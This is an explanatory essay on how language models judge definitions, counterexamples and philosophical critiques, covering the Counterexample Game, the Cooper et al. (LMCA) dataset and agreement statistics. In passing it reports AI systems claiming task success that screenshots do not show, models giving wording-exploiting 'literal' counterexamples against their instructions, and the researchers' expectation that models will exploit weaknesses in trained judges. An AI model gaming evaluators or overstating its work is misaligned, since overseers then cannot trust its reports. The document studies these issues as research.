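Haslanger's definition of "woman" raises a similar problem. On her definition, a woman is roughly someone whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that people associate with a female role in reproduction. GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 97 of 100 people, but short biographies rarely say whether their subject is subordinated, so the model must often have assumed it. In one error, it suggested that an Austrian politician probably met the condition about subordination because she had been a governor. In any case, Haslanger wanted to change how people think about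 gender, so agreement with an existing database isn't a good measure of whether her proposal succeeds.

Allen blamed Wikidata for 12 of the 18 errors, but these involved only six items, because the same ones came up under several definitions. He was also the only person who checked them. One concerned a novelist who uses the pronouns "she" and "they". GPT-4 classified the novelist as a woman under a definition based on how people identify. Allen sided with the model, though another reviewer might think pronouns are weak evidence of how someone identifies.

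In later work, Allen and Paul Groth applied the method to finding mistakes in databases and reported good results with seven language models. This makes it less likely that the first results depended on something peculiar to GPT-4, but it doesn't settle whether the models' answers are based on the definitions or on information about planets and women from their training.

### Ability, performance and understanding

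Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance on a particular task. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, stress that performance is imperfect evidence of competence, since a model can do well without the ability or badly despite having it. It can succeed without the ability because its training data contained the test questions, or because a superficial pattern happens to match the right answers. Some models that solve advanced mathematical problems still fail on altered versions of the trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

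A model can also fail at a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. In Allen's experiment, GPT-4 had to give the same answer whether it lacked information or the item clearly fell outside the concept, so even if it recognised a borderline case, it could not say so in its verdict.

A better way to test whether a model follows definitions would be to change the definition and check whether the model's verdicts change too. If "planet" meant a body that orbits the Sun and has rings, the model should classify Saturn as a planet but not Mars. Researchers could also attach the definition of lying to an invented word, so that the model couldn't rely on what it learned about lies in training.

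A model's explanations are not enough to show how it reached its answers. Allen judged that in three of GPT-4's 18 errors, the verdict didn't follow from the argument GPT-4 had just written. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that a model's written reasoning can be invalid even when its final answer is correct, so they recommend also studying the model's internal workings, for example by altering part of them and seeing how its answers change.

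Even a model that could identify lies reliably across many prompts might not understand what lying is. Millière and Buckner point out that people use "understanding" in different ways and hold different theories of meaning. On one theory, a concept gets its meaning from its connections with other concepts, so a model that can infer from "Ann lied" that Ann didn't believe what she said has grasped part of the concept of lying. Sceptics reply that words also need a connection to the world, which they think a system trained only on text lacks. Better scores on sorting cases would not settle this dispute, but they could still show whether a system can help someone in Ben's position think about what he did.

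## How well language models find counterexamples and repair definitions

Finding counterexamples is one of the few philosophical skills that researchers can test fairly directly, because people can judge a single case without first agreeing on a theory. Philosophy graduate students sometimes practise it as a game in which one player proposes a definition, another looks for a counterexample, and the first tries to repair the definition. Drucker and Mahowald, a philosopher and a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, had language models play thousands of rounds of this game and compared a model's verdicts on some of the results with those of five people.

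### The rules of the game

The experiment used 20 concepts, ten nouns and ten verbs, including "friend", "weed", "to lie" and "to forgive". Drucker wrote a simple first definition of each, such as "a person you like who also likes you" for "friend". One copy of a model then described a realistic case that the definition would classify wrongly, and another copy revised the definition to handle it. The repair instructions ruled out switching to a different concept, making the definition trivial or merely listing exceptions. The process then repeated with the revised definition.

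In some of these chains, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the counterexamples and the repairs. It ran six ten-round chains for each concept, for a total of 1,200 rounds. In the other chains, each step went at random to one of three models from different companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. These chains lasted 50 rounds each, for a total of 6,000. In half of all the chains, the models saw every earlier counterexample and repair, and in the rest they saw only the current definition.

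Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy then rated 60 counterexamples from the first, third and fifth rounds of the Opus chains, without knowing which round each came from. They counted a counterexample as valid if it showed that the definition was too broad or too narrow, and as invalid if the definition already handled the case or if the case was confusing, unrealistic or irrelevant. They also scored each counterexample from 1 (a trivial edge case) to 5 (a fundamental flaw in the definition). Opus 4.5, the model judge, rated the same 60 counterexamples and then many more that no person rated.

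### What the judge's verdict is worth

On average, the people judged 32 percent of the 60 counterexamples valid, while Opus judged 60 percent valid. Going by the people's judgements, a philosopher who asked for ten counterexamples of this quality could expect about three good ones, which is useful if bad ones are quick to dismiss.

The five people gave 300 verdicts in all. They disagreed with Opus in 108 of them, and in 96 of those cases the person rejected a counterexample that Opus had accepted. Since Opus accepted 36 of the 60 counterexamples, simple arithmetic on these figures gives the rest of the table:

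| | Person accepted | Person rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 84 | 96 | 180 |
| Judge rejected | 12 | 108 | 120 |

People accepted a counterexample in 47 percent of verdicts (84 of 180) when the judge had accepted it, and in 10 percent (12 of 120) when the judge had rejected it. The judge's rejections are therefore much more informative than its acceptances. A philosopher could use the judge to discard 40 percent of the counterexamples and lose few good ones, but would still have to read the rest, about half of which would be bad. These percentages are rough, because the 180 verdicts on counterexamples the judge accepted cover only 36 counterexamples.

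Opus accepted 88 percent of the counterexamples that people accepted and 47 percent of those they rejected, so it was much more lenient than the imaginary judge in the discussion of Strohmaier's argument from scale. If 100 of 1,000 counterexamples were good, a judge with Opus's error rates would accept about 88 good ones and 424 bad ones.

Model judges are also lenient in subjects where it is clearer who is right. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check advice that language models had written for students about bugs in their programs. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 percent of the advice that human experts considered valid, but rejected less than 25 percent of what the experts considered invalid. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at catching bad advice. It caught 53.5 percent, and wrongly rejected about 16 percent of the good advice. Opus did about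 as well on counterexamples, measured against the people's verdicts.

*OSReward* (2026) suggests one cause of such leniency. Its judges had to decide whether AI systems had completed tasks on a computer, and they wrongly accepted three times as often as they wrongly rejected, or about twice as often for the strongest judges. The judges relied much more on the system's own account of its actions than on the screenshots, so they tended to miss failures when the system claimed success. A confidently written counterexample might mislead a judge in a similar way, although Drucker and Mahowald did not test this.

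The examples in a judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) reports that when most of the examples were accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 points above the human consensus. An equally strong tilt towards rejected answers left the rate close to the consensus. Showing a judge a collection of famous counterexamples to teach it good taste could therefore make it more lenient.

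### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Drucker and Mahowald also compared the judge with the majority of the five people, and found that they agreed on 68 percent of the counterexamples. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because two raters can often agree by chance. If two raters choose at random, with one accepting 60 percent of cases and the other 30 percent, both will accept 18 percent and both will reject 28 percent, so they will agree on 46 percent.

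Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two raters always agree, 0 if they agree exactly as often as chance would predict, and negative if they agree less often. For the judge and the human majority, kappa was 0.42, meaning that their agreement was a little over two-fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Observed agreement was 68 percent, which implies that chance agreement was about 45 percent, since (0.68 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45) is about 0.42. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 60 counterexamples, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.25 to 0.59.

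These figures also imply that the majority accepted 17 of the 60 counterexamples and that the judge accepted all 17. So the judge never rejected a counterexample that most of the people accepted, which strengthens the case for using it to discard bad ones.

The people did not agree with one another very well either. Kappa ranged from 0.10 to 0.38 for pairs of people and from 0.23 to 0.46 for Opus paired with each person. On average, Opus agreed with a person slightly better than two people agreed with each other (mean kappa 0.33 against 0.27, again calculated from the pairwise values).

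Opus's kappa doesn't show that it is as good a judge as a person. Kappa corrects for chance agreement using each rater's own acceptance rate, so a judge can get a respectable kappa while accepting nearly twice as many counterexamples as everyone else. Kappa also depends heavily on how common each verdict is, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa values can't be compared reliably across studies. The two people who agreed most often, on 78 percent of the counterexamples, had a kappa of only 0.34. Their chance agreement must have been about 67 percent, presumably because both rejected most of what they read.

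The importance scores are more encouraging. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the people's combined scores, where 1 would be a perfect match. Correlations between pairs of people ranged from 0.23 to 0.52. So although people often disagree about whether a counterexample works, some counterexamples do seem better than others, and a model can partly identify the better ones.

### Poker, neighbours, make-believe and milk

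The counterexample of the miserable poker player, which refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, convinced all five people and Opus. Repairing the definition is harder. Someone could redefine a game as an activity done for fun or for money, but then a child whose parents force him to play chess would require another exception. Suits's definition, which doesn't mention enjoyment, covers both players. Drucker and Mahowald found that models often repaired definitions by adding exceptions, although they were instructed not to.

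The counterexample of the rural family whose nearest neighbour lives two miles away contains a different error, an overly literal reading of "close proximity". Opus wrote this counterexample and later rejected it when acting as judge. A model can therefore recognise some of its own bad counterexamples, so it makes sense to have it check its counterexamples before anyone sees them.

Opus appealed to authority to argue that make-believe without fixed rules is a game. It wrote that developmental psychologists and game theorists classify it as one, and that it counts as one in ordinary usage. But game theory is the mathematics of strategic choice, so game theorists have no special knowledge of children's make-believe. Ordinary usage is relevant, but Opus gave no evidence of it. Most of the five people disagreed with Opus, though one found its verdict plausible. However, all five came from one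 university and are not a representative sample of English speakers. Many parents would probably agree with Opus, so its conclusion may be right even though part of its argument is bad.

The last case concerns a definition of accusing someone as saying that they did something wrong. In the counterexample, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted it, apparently because she accuses the child without saying that leaving the milk out is wrong. A fourth thought the definition already covered her remark. The fifth pointed out that the definition has two readings:

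- The speaker says that someone did a certain thing, and that thing is in fact wrong.
- The speaker says that someone did a certain thing and that it was wrong.

If leaving the milk out is wrong, the mother's remark fits the definition on the first reading but not on the second. So whether the counterexample is too literal depends on what the definition means. The counterexample is most useful for revealing this ambiguity, which a verdict of "valid" or "invalid" would hide.

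In explaining its verdicts, Opus also almost always quoted particular clauses of the definition and suggested refinements, while the people tended to give a short verdict and were more likely to say that they were unsure. Opus's longer explanations were not better in the case of make-believe, though a reader could easily think they were.

### Longer definitions that are no more accurate

In the mixed chains, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average over 50 rounds. Opus rated them for accuracy and conciseness on five-point scales. Accuracy rose a little in the first two rounds and then levelled off, while conciseness fell from 4.9 to 1.7. If each counterexample had exposed a real fault and each repair had removed it, the definitions would have improved with every round.

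The counterexamples got worse as well. In the Opus chains, the judge accepted 69 percent of the counterexamples to the original definitions, 42 to 50 percent in the next two rounds, and only 17 to 30 percent in the last five. In the mixed chains, the share fell from 48 percent to 9 percent. This must be partly because the early rounds removed the original definitions' obvious faults. But if the accuracy ratings are right, the definitions in the mixed chains were no better after 50 rounds than after two, so a lack of remaining faults can't fully explain the decline.

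Drucker and Mahowald treat the judge's acceptance rates as upper bounds on what people would accept. This is reasonable for the early rounds, where people checked some of the counterexamples, but less certain for later rounds. The later acceptance rate of 9 percent would be impossible if the judge still accepted 47 percent of bad counterexamples. Either the judge became stricter or the late counterexamples were much more obviously bad. Nobody knows which, because people rated no counterexamples from after the fifth round.

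The design of the game probably made the definitions worse. Every counterexample went to the repair stage, where the model had instructions to revise the definition even if the counterexample was bad. A human player could have dismissed the case of the rural family and left the definition of "neighbour" alone. Drucker and Mahowald mention that repairs may have addressed problems that didn't exist. Going by the human ratings, this would have happened in about two-thirds of the early rounds that people rated.

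Some repairs also undid earlier ones. Drucker and Mahowald had a model list the conditions in each concept's definitions and track them from round to round. In the definitions of "expert", the requirement to understand principles, and not just know a lot, appeared and disappeared about four times in each ten-round chain. This could happen if each repair met only the latest objection. A mechanic who can mend any engine but can't explain how engines work seems to be an expert, which is a reason to drop the requirement. But a quiz champion who has memorised thousands of facts about engines doesn't seem to be one, which is a reason to restore it. By contrast, the condition that forgiving someone involves giving up resentment stayed in nearly every chain.

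One might expect a record of earlier rounds to prevent such circles. Yet in the Opus chains the judge accepted 35 percent of counterexamples from models that saw the whole history and 36 percent from those that saw only the current definition. The figures for the mixed chains were 16.7 and 18 percent. (The overall figure given for the mixed chains is 21 percent, which can't be an average of those two, so it presumably covers a different sample.)

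Repeated revision has disappointing results in other tasks too. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), vague requests for improvement often stopped helping or lowered quality after a few turns, and programs grew longer without meaningful change. Specific requests worked better. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) found that when a model kept revising its own answers, almost all the benefit came from the first revision. Using a different model didn't produce lasting gains either, though the two models made different errors on about 30 percent of the questions. The paper recommends using the computation for fresh attempts or outside checks instead. For the Counterexample Game, that would mean asking for ten separate definitions of "friend" and comparing them, rather than repairing one definition ten times.

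Drucker and Mahowald suggest that the models may treat length as a sign of quality. There is evidence of this bias in model judges, although *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found it much weaker in stronger judges. On its measure, the effect of adding meaningless padding to an answer fell from 0.547 for a small model to roughly 0.13 for the strongest. In the Counterexample Game, Opus as judge did not rate longer definitions as more accurate. If the models did favour length, this probably affected how they wrote definitions more than how they graded them.

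### Concepts that are easier to attack

The judge accepted 55 percent of the Opus chains' counterexamples to definitions of "neighbour", 52 percent for "to forgive" and 48 percent for "weed", but only 15 percent for "to cheat" and 12 percent for "mistake". These differences were fairly consistent across separate chains, so they seem to come from the concepts themselves or from what the models have learned about them.

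The numbers don't show which concepts the models understand best. A low figure could mean that the definition had few faults, or that the model missed some. Drucker and Mahowald add that philosophers have written a great deal about lying, consent and knowledge, so a model may produce decent definitions of these by drawing on its training data. Results on "to lie" may therefore overstate how well a model can help with a concept that philosophers have neglected.

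### Newer models and the missing human players

The models in this experiment are no longer the strongest, and nobody appears to have repeated it with newer ones. There is some reason to expect better results, because Opus's counterexamples did better than those from the mixed chains, and Cooper and colleagues found that newer models from the same company are typically better at judging philosophical arguments. They found no sign in their rankings that training models to please users, or to be safe, makes them worse at questioning accepted ideas, which they had considered possible.

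Newer models have become much better at finding counterexamples in mathematics. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as reported in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model finds a counterexample by informal reasoning and then writes a formal proof that it works, which a program such as Lean verifies. Philosophy lacks this kind of check, because no program can verify a judgement such as "two miles is close".

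Even in mathematics, a counterexample can refute a conjecture as worded but not as intended. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, gave 200 randomly chosen conjectures from recent papers to GPT-5.6 Sol and passed the ones it left unresolved to stronger models, ending with GPT-6 Astra Pro. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 of them. Some were trivial cases that the mathematicians had almost certainly meant to exclude, such as a graph with a single point, which the model itself labelled a "literal counterexample". The models produced these even though their instructions were to interpret each conjecture in the spirit its authors intended. Models used as reviewers classified a significant share of the counterexamples from the first two attempts as exploiting imprecise wording, but no experts checked these classifications.

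This resembles the mistake about neighbours, but a single-point graph that violates a conjecture as written shows that the conjecture's wording needs correcting, whereas the rural family fitted the definition of "neighbour" as it stood. A philosopher can also learn from a counterexample that only exposes careless wording, provided that the system says it does only that. GPT-6 Astra Pro's six counterexamples to conjectures that had survived two earlier attempts were less routine, and the reviewers classed five of them as requiring a choice that was not obvious. So the newest models might do better in the later rounds of the Counterexample Game than the older ones did.

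It is also unclear how badly the older models did, because no people played the game under the same conditions. Drucker and Mahowald point out that philosophers have improved their analyses of causation and other concepts over long periods. But those philosophers could spend months on a reply, ignore weak objections and abandon a definition that had become too complicated. A graduate student who had to answer 50 counterexamples in a row, without being allowed to dismiss any, might also produce a 95-word definition of "friend".

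## How well language models judge philosophical arguments

In the Counterexample Game, models had to decide whether a single case fitted a definition. Many philosophical objections instead attack a premise or deny that the conclusion follows. Someone who has read an argument about free will and a reply to it may want an AI system to judge the reply. Cooper and colleagues built their dataset to measure how well language models do this. It contains short statements of a view, called positions, and critiques of those positions, with scores from human experts.

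### Why context helps

The project depends on the claim that people can agree about arguments more easily than about conclusions. Cooper and colleagues add that an argument is easier to judge when the judge can see what it responds to, and that judging one feature at a time sometimes helps.

Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism. Bob could object that many people think it wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, or he could raise the problem of infinite amounts of well-being. The trolley objection attacks something more central to the theory, but it is easier to dispute because it relies on an intuition that Alice may not share. Bob's listeners can see these differences without deciding whether utilitarianism is true, but a single mark for each objection would not show them.

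Cooper and colleagues also assume that judging arguments well helps people reach good conclusions. They support this by noting that people usually construct and consider arguments in order to reach conclusions. That is weaker evidence, since people could do this and still reach wrong conclusions.

### 951 critiques and seven scales

The 2025 version of the dataset has 442 positions on subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. The researchers adapted 168 of them from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and online forums. Most of the rest came from students' coursework, language models and other datasets.

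Language models wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, the researchers generated many, had their best model judges rate them, and picked from those the judges disagreed about. They also added some that the judges had rated highly, whether or not the judges were right. The dataset is therefore probably harder for models than an ordinary collection of objections.

Rating a short critique took a person 5 to 15 minutes on average. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951. Caspar Oesterheld rated 211, Alexander Kastner 130, Chi Nguyen 103, and two people outside the author team, Lukas Gloor and Lukas Finnveden, rated 43 and 25. Most critiques have a rating from Cooper alone. The raters gave scores from 0 to 1 on seven scales:

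- centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false;
- strength: how far the critique refutes those claims;
- correctness: how much of what the critique says is true;
- clarity: how precisely a careful reader can tell what it means;
- dead weight: how much of the text contributes nothing;
- single issue: whether it keeps to one point;
- overall: how good it is, all things considered.

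Centrality and strength have a rough numerical meaning. Suppose someone argues that Z is true if either X or Y is, and gives X and Y independent chances of 50 percent, so that Z has a chance of 75 percent. If X were false, the chance of Z would fall by a third, to 50 percent, so an attack on X has a centrality of about one third. A critique that only halves the chance of X has a strength of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives one sixth, which matches the fall in the chance of Z from 75 to 62.5 percent.

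Raters often can't tell whether a critique is a weak attack on a central claim or a strong attack on a minor one. One position is that approval voting, in which people vote for every candidate they approve of, is good partly because it lets them be honest instead of strategic. In the critique's example, Alice likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If she is sure that C will lose and fears that B might beat A, she should vote only for A, so she has to think strategically. Cooper gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Finnveden gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying centrality by strength gives similar results, 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave the critique 0.35 overall. The researchers therefore use only the product when they score models.

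Under the rubric, the written guide to the scales, an appeal to authority adds nothing to a critique's strength, so "most philosophers reject dualism" doesn't count against someone who has argued that mind and body are separate. Opus's appeal to developmental psychologists about make-believe would have added nothing either. Adding a bad argument to a good one lowers the critique's correctness but usually not its strength. If a position has several plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one on which the critique does worst.

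### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers hold that purely factual statements never imply that anybody ought to do anything. One position in the dataset claims to refute this with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

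The argument probably comes from a 1995 article by the philosopher Mark Nelson, although Cooper and colleagues don't name a source. Both premises look factual, since one reports what somebody thinks and the other describes how accurate her beliefs are, but the conclusion that follows from them is moral.

According to one critique, premise 1 already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only reports a belief. A historian who writes that many Romans thought slavery was permissible hasn't made a moral claim about slavery. Similarly, someone who is sure that Bertie should stay single can accept premise 1 without changing their mind.

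Another critique attacks premise 2. The argument works only if that premise covers Aunt Dahlia's moral beliefs. But then the premise implies that whenever she thinks somebody ought to do something, they ought to do it, which is a moral claim. The person who thinks Bertie should stay single would have to reject premise 2, and their reason would be moral.

Three raters gave the critique of premise 1 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the critique of premise 2 scores of 0.95, 1 and 1. They were clearly right about which is better. Their perfect scores for the strength of the critique of premise 2 may be slightly too high, because a defender of the premise could reply that it would be true even if Aunt Dahlia had only ever had beliefs about the weather, so it isn't itself a moral claim. A supporter of the critique can answer that the argument needs premise 2 to cover more than the weather,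 but this doesn't settle the dispute.

Claude Opus 4 gave the failed critique of premise 1 a score of 0.9. It accepted the critique on the grounds that the premise "smuggles in normative content through the belief's content", even though its explanation included the fact that defeats the critique, which is that the premise describes a belief. The mistake is tempting because premise 1 does contain the word "ought", and the critique is wrong only about why the argument fails to derive an "ought" from facts alone.

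Cooper and colleagues call this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much reasoning. They found that techniques such as putting rated examples in the prompt can make models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes.

### Scoring one mistake

The researchers have two ways of scoring a judge. One adds up its errors on the different scales, with more weight on the important ones. For Opus 4's rating of the failed critique, measured against Cooper's ratings, the sum is:

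| Scale | Cooper | Opus 4 | Error | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Centrality × strength | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Correctness | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Clarity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Dead weight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Single issue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Total | | | | | 0.73 |

If the human rater scores a critique below 0.5 for clarity, the loss uses only the overall and clarity scores, because people can't reliably judge the strength of a critique they don't understand.

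Cooper's zero for correctness looks too low by her own rubric. Both this critique and the critique of premise 2, which she gave full marks for correctness, begin with the statement that the argument is valid but doesn't get from "is" to "ought". Oesterheld gave the failed critique 0.2 for correctness, and Opus's loss against his ratings would be 0.71. The difference is small, but the human scores are evidently not exact.

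GPT-5 had the lowest average loss of this kind, 0.211 over 933 critiques, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 0.222. The average overall rating in the dataset is only a little above 0.3, so a judge that is too generous and gives most critiques 0.7 will do badly even if it ranks them correctly.

### Scoring the order

The other score, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses only the order in which the model ranks critiques of the same position. For each pair of critiques, the loss is zero if the model prefers the same one as the human rater. If it prefers the other one, the loss is the difference between the human's two overall ratings. If the model gives both the same score, the loss is half that difference.

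Suppose a human gives three critiques 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and a model gives them 0.7, 0.8 and 0.7:

- The model wrongly prefers the critique with 0.4 to the one with 0.9, which costs 0.5.
- It ties the critiques with 0.9 and 0.1, which costs half of 0.8, or 0.4.
- It correctly prefers the critique with 0.4 to the one with 0.1, which costs nothing.

The average over the three pairs is 0.3. The researchers then average over all positions. (Their printed formula for ties uses the model's ratings, which would always give zero, but their example uses the human ratings.) Weighting mistakes this way makes sense because a human preference of 0.45 over 0.43 may be little more than noise.

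On 856 pairs of critiques, GPT-5 had an error of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings. Weighting each pair by the difference between Cooper's ratings, this means GPT-5 put a little under a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order, compared with about half for random ratings. OpenAI's o3-pro scored 0.083, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.090 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.115. These figures are uncertain by nearly 0.02 either way, so the order of the first few models could easily be different. GPT-4o, which gave the popular moral advice that Dillion and colleagues studied, scored 0.146. The small model GPT-4.1 nano did no better than chance.

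A model can be good at ordering critiques and bad at grading them. Gemini 2.5 Flash ordered them better than the small GPT-5 nano (0.118 against 0.152), but its loss on the separate scales was higher (0.375 against 0.312). A philosopher who has collected ten objections can use a judge that orders them well to decide which to read first, but finding out whether a single objection refutes their view requires accurate grading.

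### How close GPT-5 came to a second expert

An average loss of 0.211 is hard to interpret without knowing how much experts disagree. On the 209 critiques that Cooper and Oesterheld both rated, Oesterheld's ratings had a loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings, while GPT-5's had a loss of 0.208. Nguyen and Kastner had losses of 0.151 and 0.159 on the critiques they rated. All three colleagues were closer to Cooper than GPT-5, the best model of 2025, but not by a huge margin.

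Some of the colleagues' advantage could come from having worked with Cooper on the project, since they presumably knew how she understood the rubric. A capable philosopher from another department might have come no closer to her ratings than GPT-5 did, but nobody tested this.

### Extra "thinking"

Many newer models have a "thinking" mode, in which they write out extended reasoning before they answer. Developers train this ability largely on problems with verifiable feedback. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it, by changing a setting or using a closely related model. Their ranking errors were:

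| Model | Without "thinking" | With "thinking" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.112 | 0.118 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.146 | 0.135 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.139 | 0.138 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.142 | 0.149 |
| Mistral Medium and Magistral Medium | 0.145 | 0.141 |
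| Mistral Small and Magistral Small | 0.165 | 0.150 |

"Thinking" lowered the error in six pairs, raised it in three and left one unchanged. None of the changes was larger than the uncertainty in the figures.

Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that training on mathematics and programming doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. This would fit Dai's argument that philosophical judgment may lag behind other abilities, but the experiment doesn't test their guess. The prompt already asked every model to think step by step, so "thinking" could only help if it added to that reasoning. The test might also have missed a small benefit.

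A later comparison suggests that some reasoning is better than none. The blog post *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports a small evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.8 had a ranking error of 0.065 when it gave only a number and 0.050 when it reasoned first. For a smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, the error fell from 0.108 to 0.100.

### Seven hours of discussion

To see how much the ratings depend on the rater, Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner all rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Gloor rated 43 of these critiques and Finnveden 23. They began without seeing one another's ratings, then discussed their disagreements in two meetings totalling seven or eight hours, and also in writing. Their instructions were to change a rating only for a reason to do with the critique or the position, not just because the others disagreed.

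The researchers compared the six raters and GPT-5 with the average of the final ratings. The raters' average losses ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169. The comparison somewhat favours the human raters, because their own ratings counted towards the average and GPT-5 took no part in the discussion. Cooper reduced her loss from 0.123 to 0.077 just by rechecking her ratings before the discussion, so some of the disagreement between experts comes from carelessness that rechecking can correct.

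Most of the large disagreements arose because raters had read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail from a successful refutation. The discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less, which is still a noticeable gap on a scale where 0.5 means a significant problem for the position and 1 means a refutation. But in one case the raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique even though they disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct. This supports the claim that people can judge an argument without first settling the question it is about.

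Three disagreements stayed large. In one, each side continued to find the other's interpretation implausible.

Another critique challenged the position that being poor doesn't make anyone less free, because only active interference by other people can do that. It compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs soon after birth. Neither can walk, so it seems odd to say that one is free to walk and the other isn't. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The comparison will convince readers who already think that freedom depends on what a person can do, but those who think it depends on what others have done to that person can reply that the first person is unlucky and the second is unfree. The raters' judgments of the argument probably depended partly on their views on freedom.

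The last disagreement was about a proposal that every residential district should match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by moving households and compensating them. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70. The raters disagreed about how far the proposal already accounted for this point. Anyone who proposes relocating families presumably knows that some won't want to go, so the critique may add nothing new. But the proposer may still have given people's choices too little weight, and how much weight those choices deserve is a disputed moral question.

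### Whose judgment the models are matching

Cooper's ratings are the standard in the main rankings, so a model that judged an argument better than she did would lose points. She reviewed the cases where she disagreed most with the strongest model judges. This can catch mistakes, but it may also move the standard towards the models' opinions.

The other raters are her co-authors and two people they thank for helpful discussions. Their shared background could affect the scores even when they agree. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique appeals to person-affecting views, on which an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody. The deaf child would otherwise not have existed, so choosing that embryo isn't worse for them. Many people find such views intuitive, but philosophers have well-known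 arguments against them, and the raters weren't sure how much weight to give those arguments. People who know the arguments well may give the critique a lower score than other thoughtful readers would. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. The problem is common. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of datasets on argument quality, found little social diversity among raters.

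Cooper and colleagues suspect that a model could also do well by noticing differences in style, without following the arguments. The dataset's model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, and the long ones that the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but they could often guess, so the same differences might have influenced them too. The researchers' announcement of the dataset, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, calls it "half-baked", though also of very high quality compared with typical AI datasets.

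### Training a judge on the ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* investigates how much the problem of style matters. The researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the expert ratings and tested it on critiques it had not seen. Training closed about half the gap between Qwen and Opus 4.8.

Most of the improvement came from critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. In one test, Qwen before training scored 29 percent of the bad critiques written by models at 0.9 or higher, and 10 percent of the bad ones written by people. After training, it scored none of them that high. Perhaps the untrained model gave high scores to fluent, confident writing even when the reasoning was bad. But the dataset's builders had chosen some of the model-written critiques because judges overrated them, which could also explain part of the difference.

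The trained model kept its advantage when the critiques were rewritten, so memorising how bad critiques are worded cannot be the whole explanation. However, a cue such as a confident tone can survive rewriting, and the training may also have taught the model one expert's tastes. On Mandarin translations, the trained model did worse than the untrained model in two of the five tests. The researchers suspect that they stopped training too early, because in one of the other tests longer training cut the error on the translations from 0.084 to 0.055.

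The researchers hope to use such judges to train models to reason better, but they expect the models to exploit the judges' weaknesses. Dai objects to training AI systems on human evaluations of philosophy for the same reason.

### Scores from 2026

The models in the original rankings are now old. Opus 4.8's error of 0.050 is much lower than GPT-5's 0.080, although the two figures come from different evaluations. The dataset has grown to 560 positions and 1,461 critiques. Its builders, who work at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, now call it LMCA, for Language Model Conceptual Argumentation.

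LMCA's main score has also changed. It is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The builders estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85, because human ratings are noisy. Rating everything too high by the same amount doesn't lower a correlation, so a model with a high score could still be overgenerous when someone asks whether a single objection succeeds.

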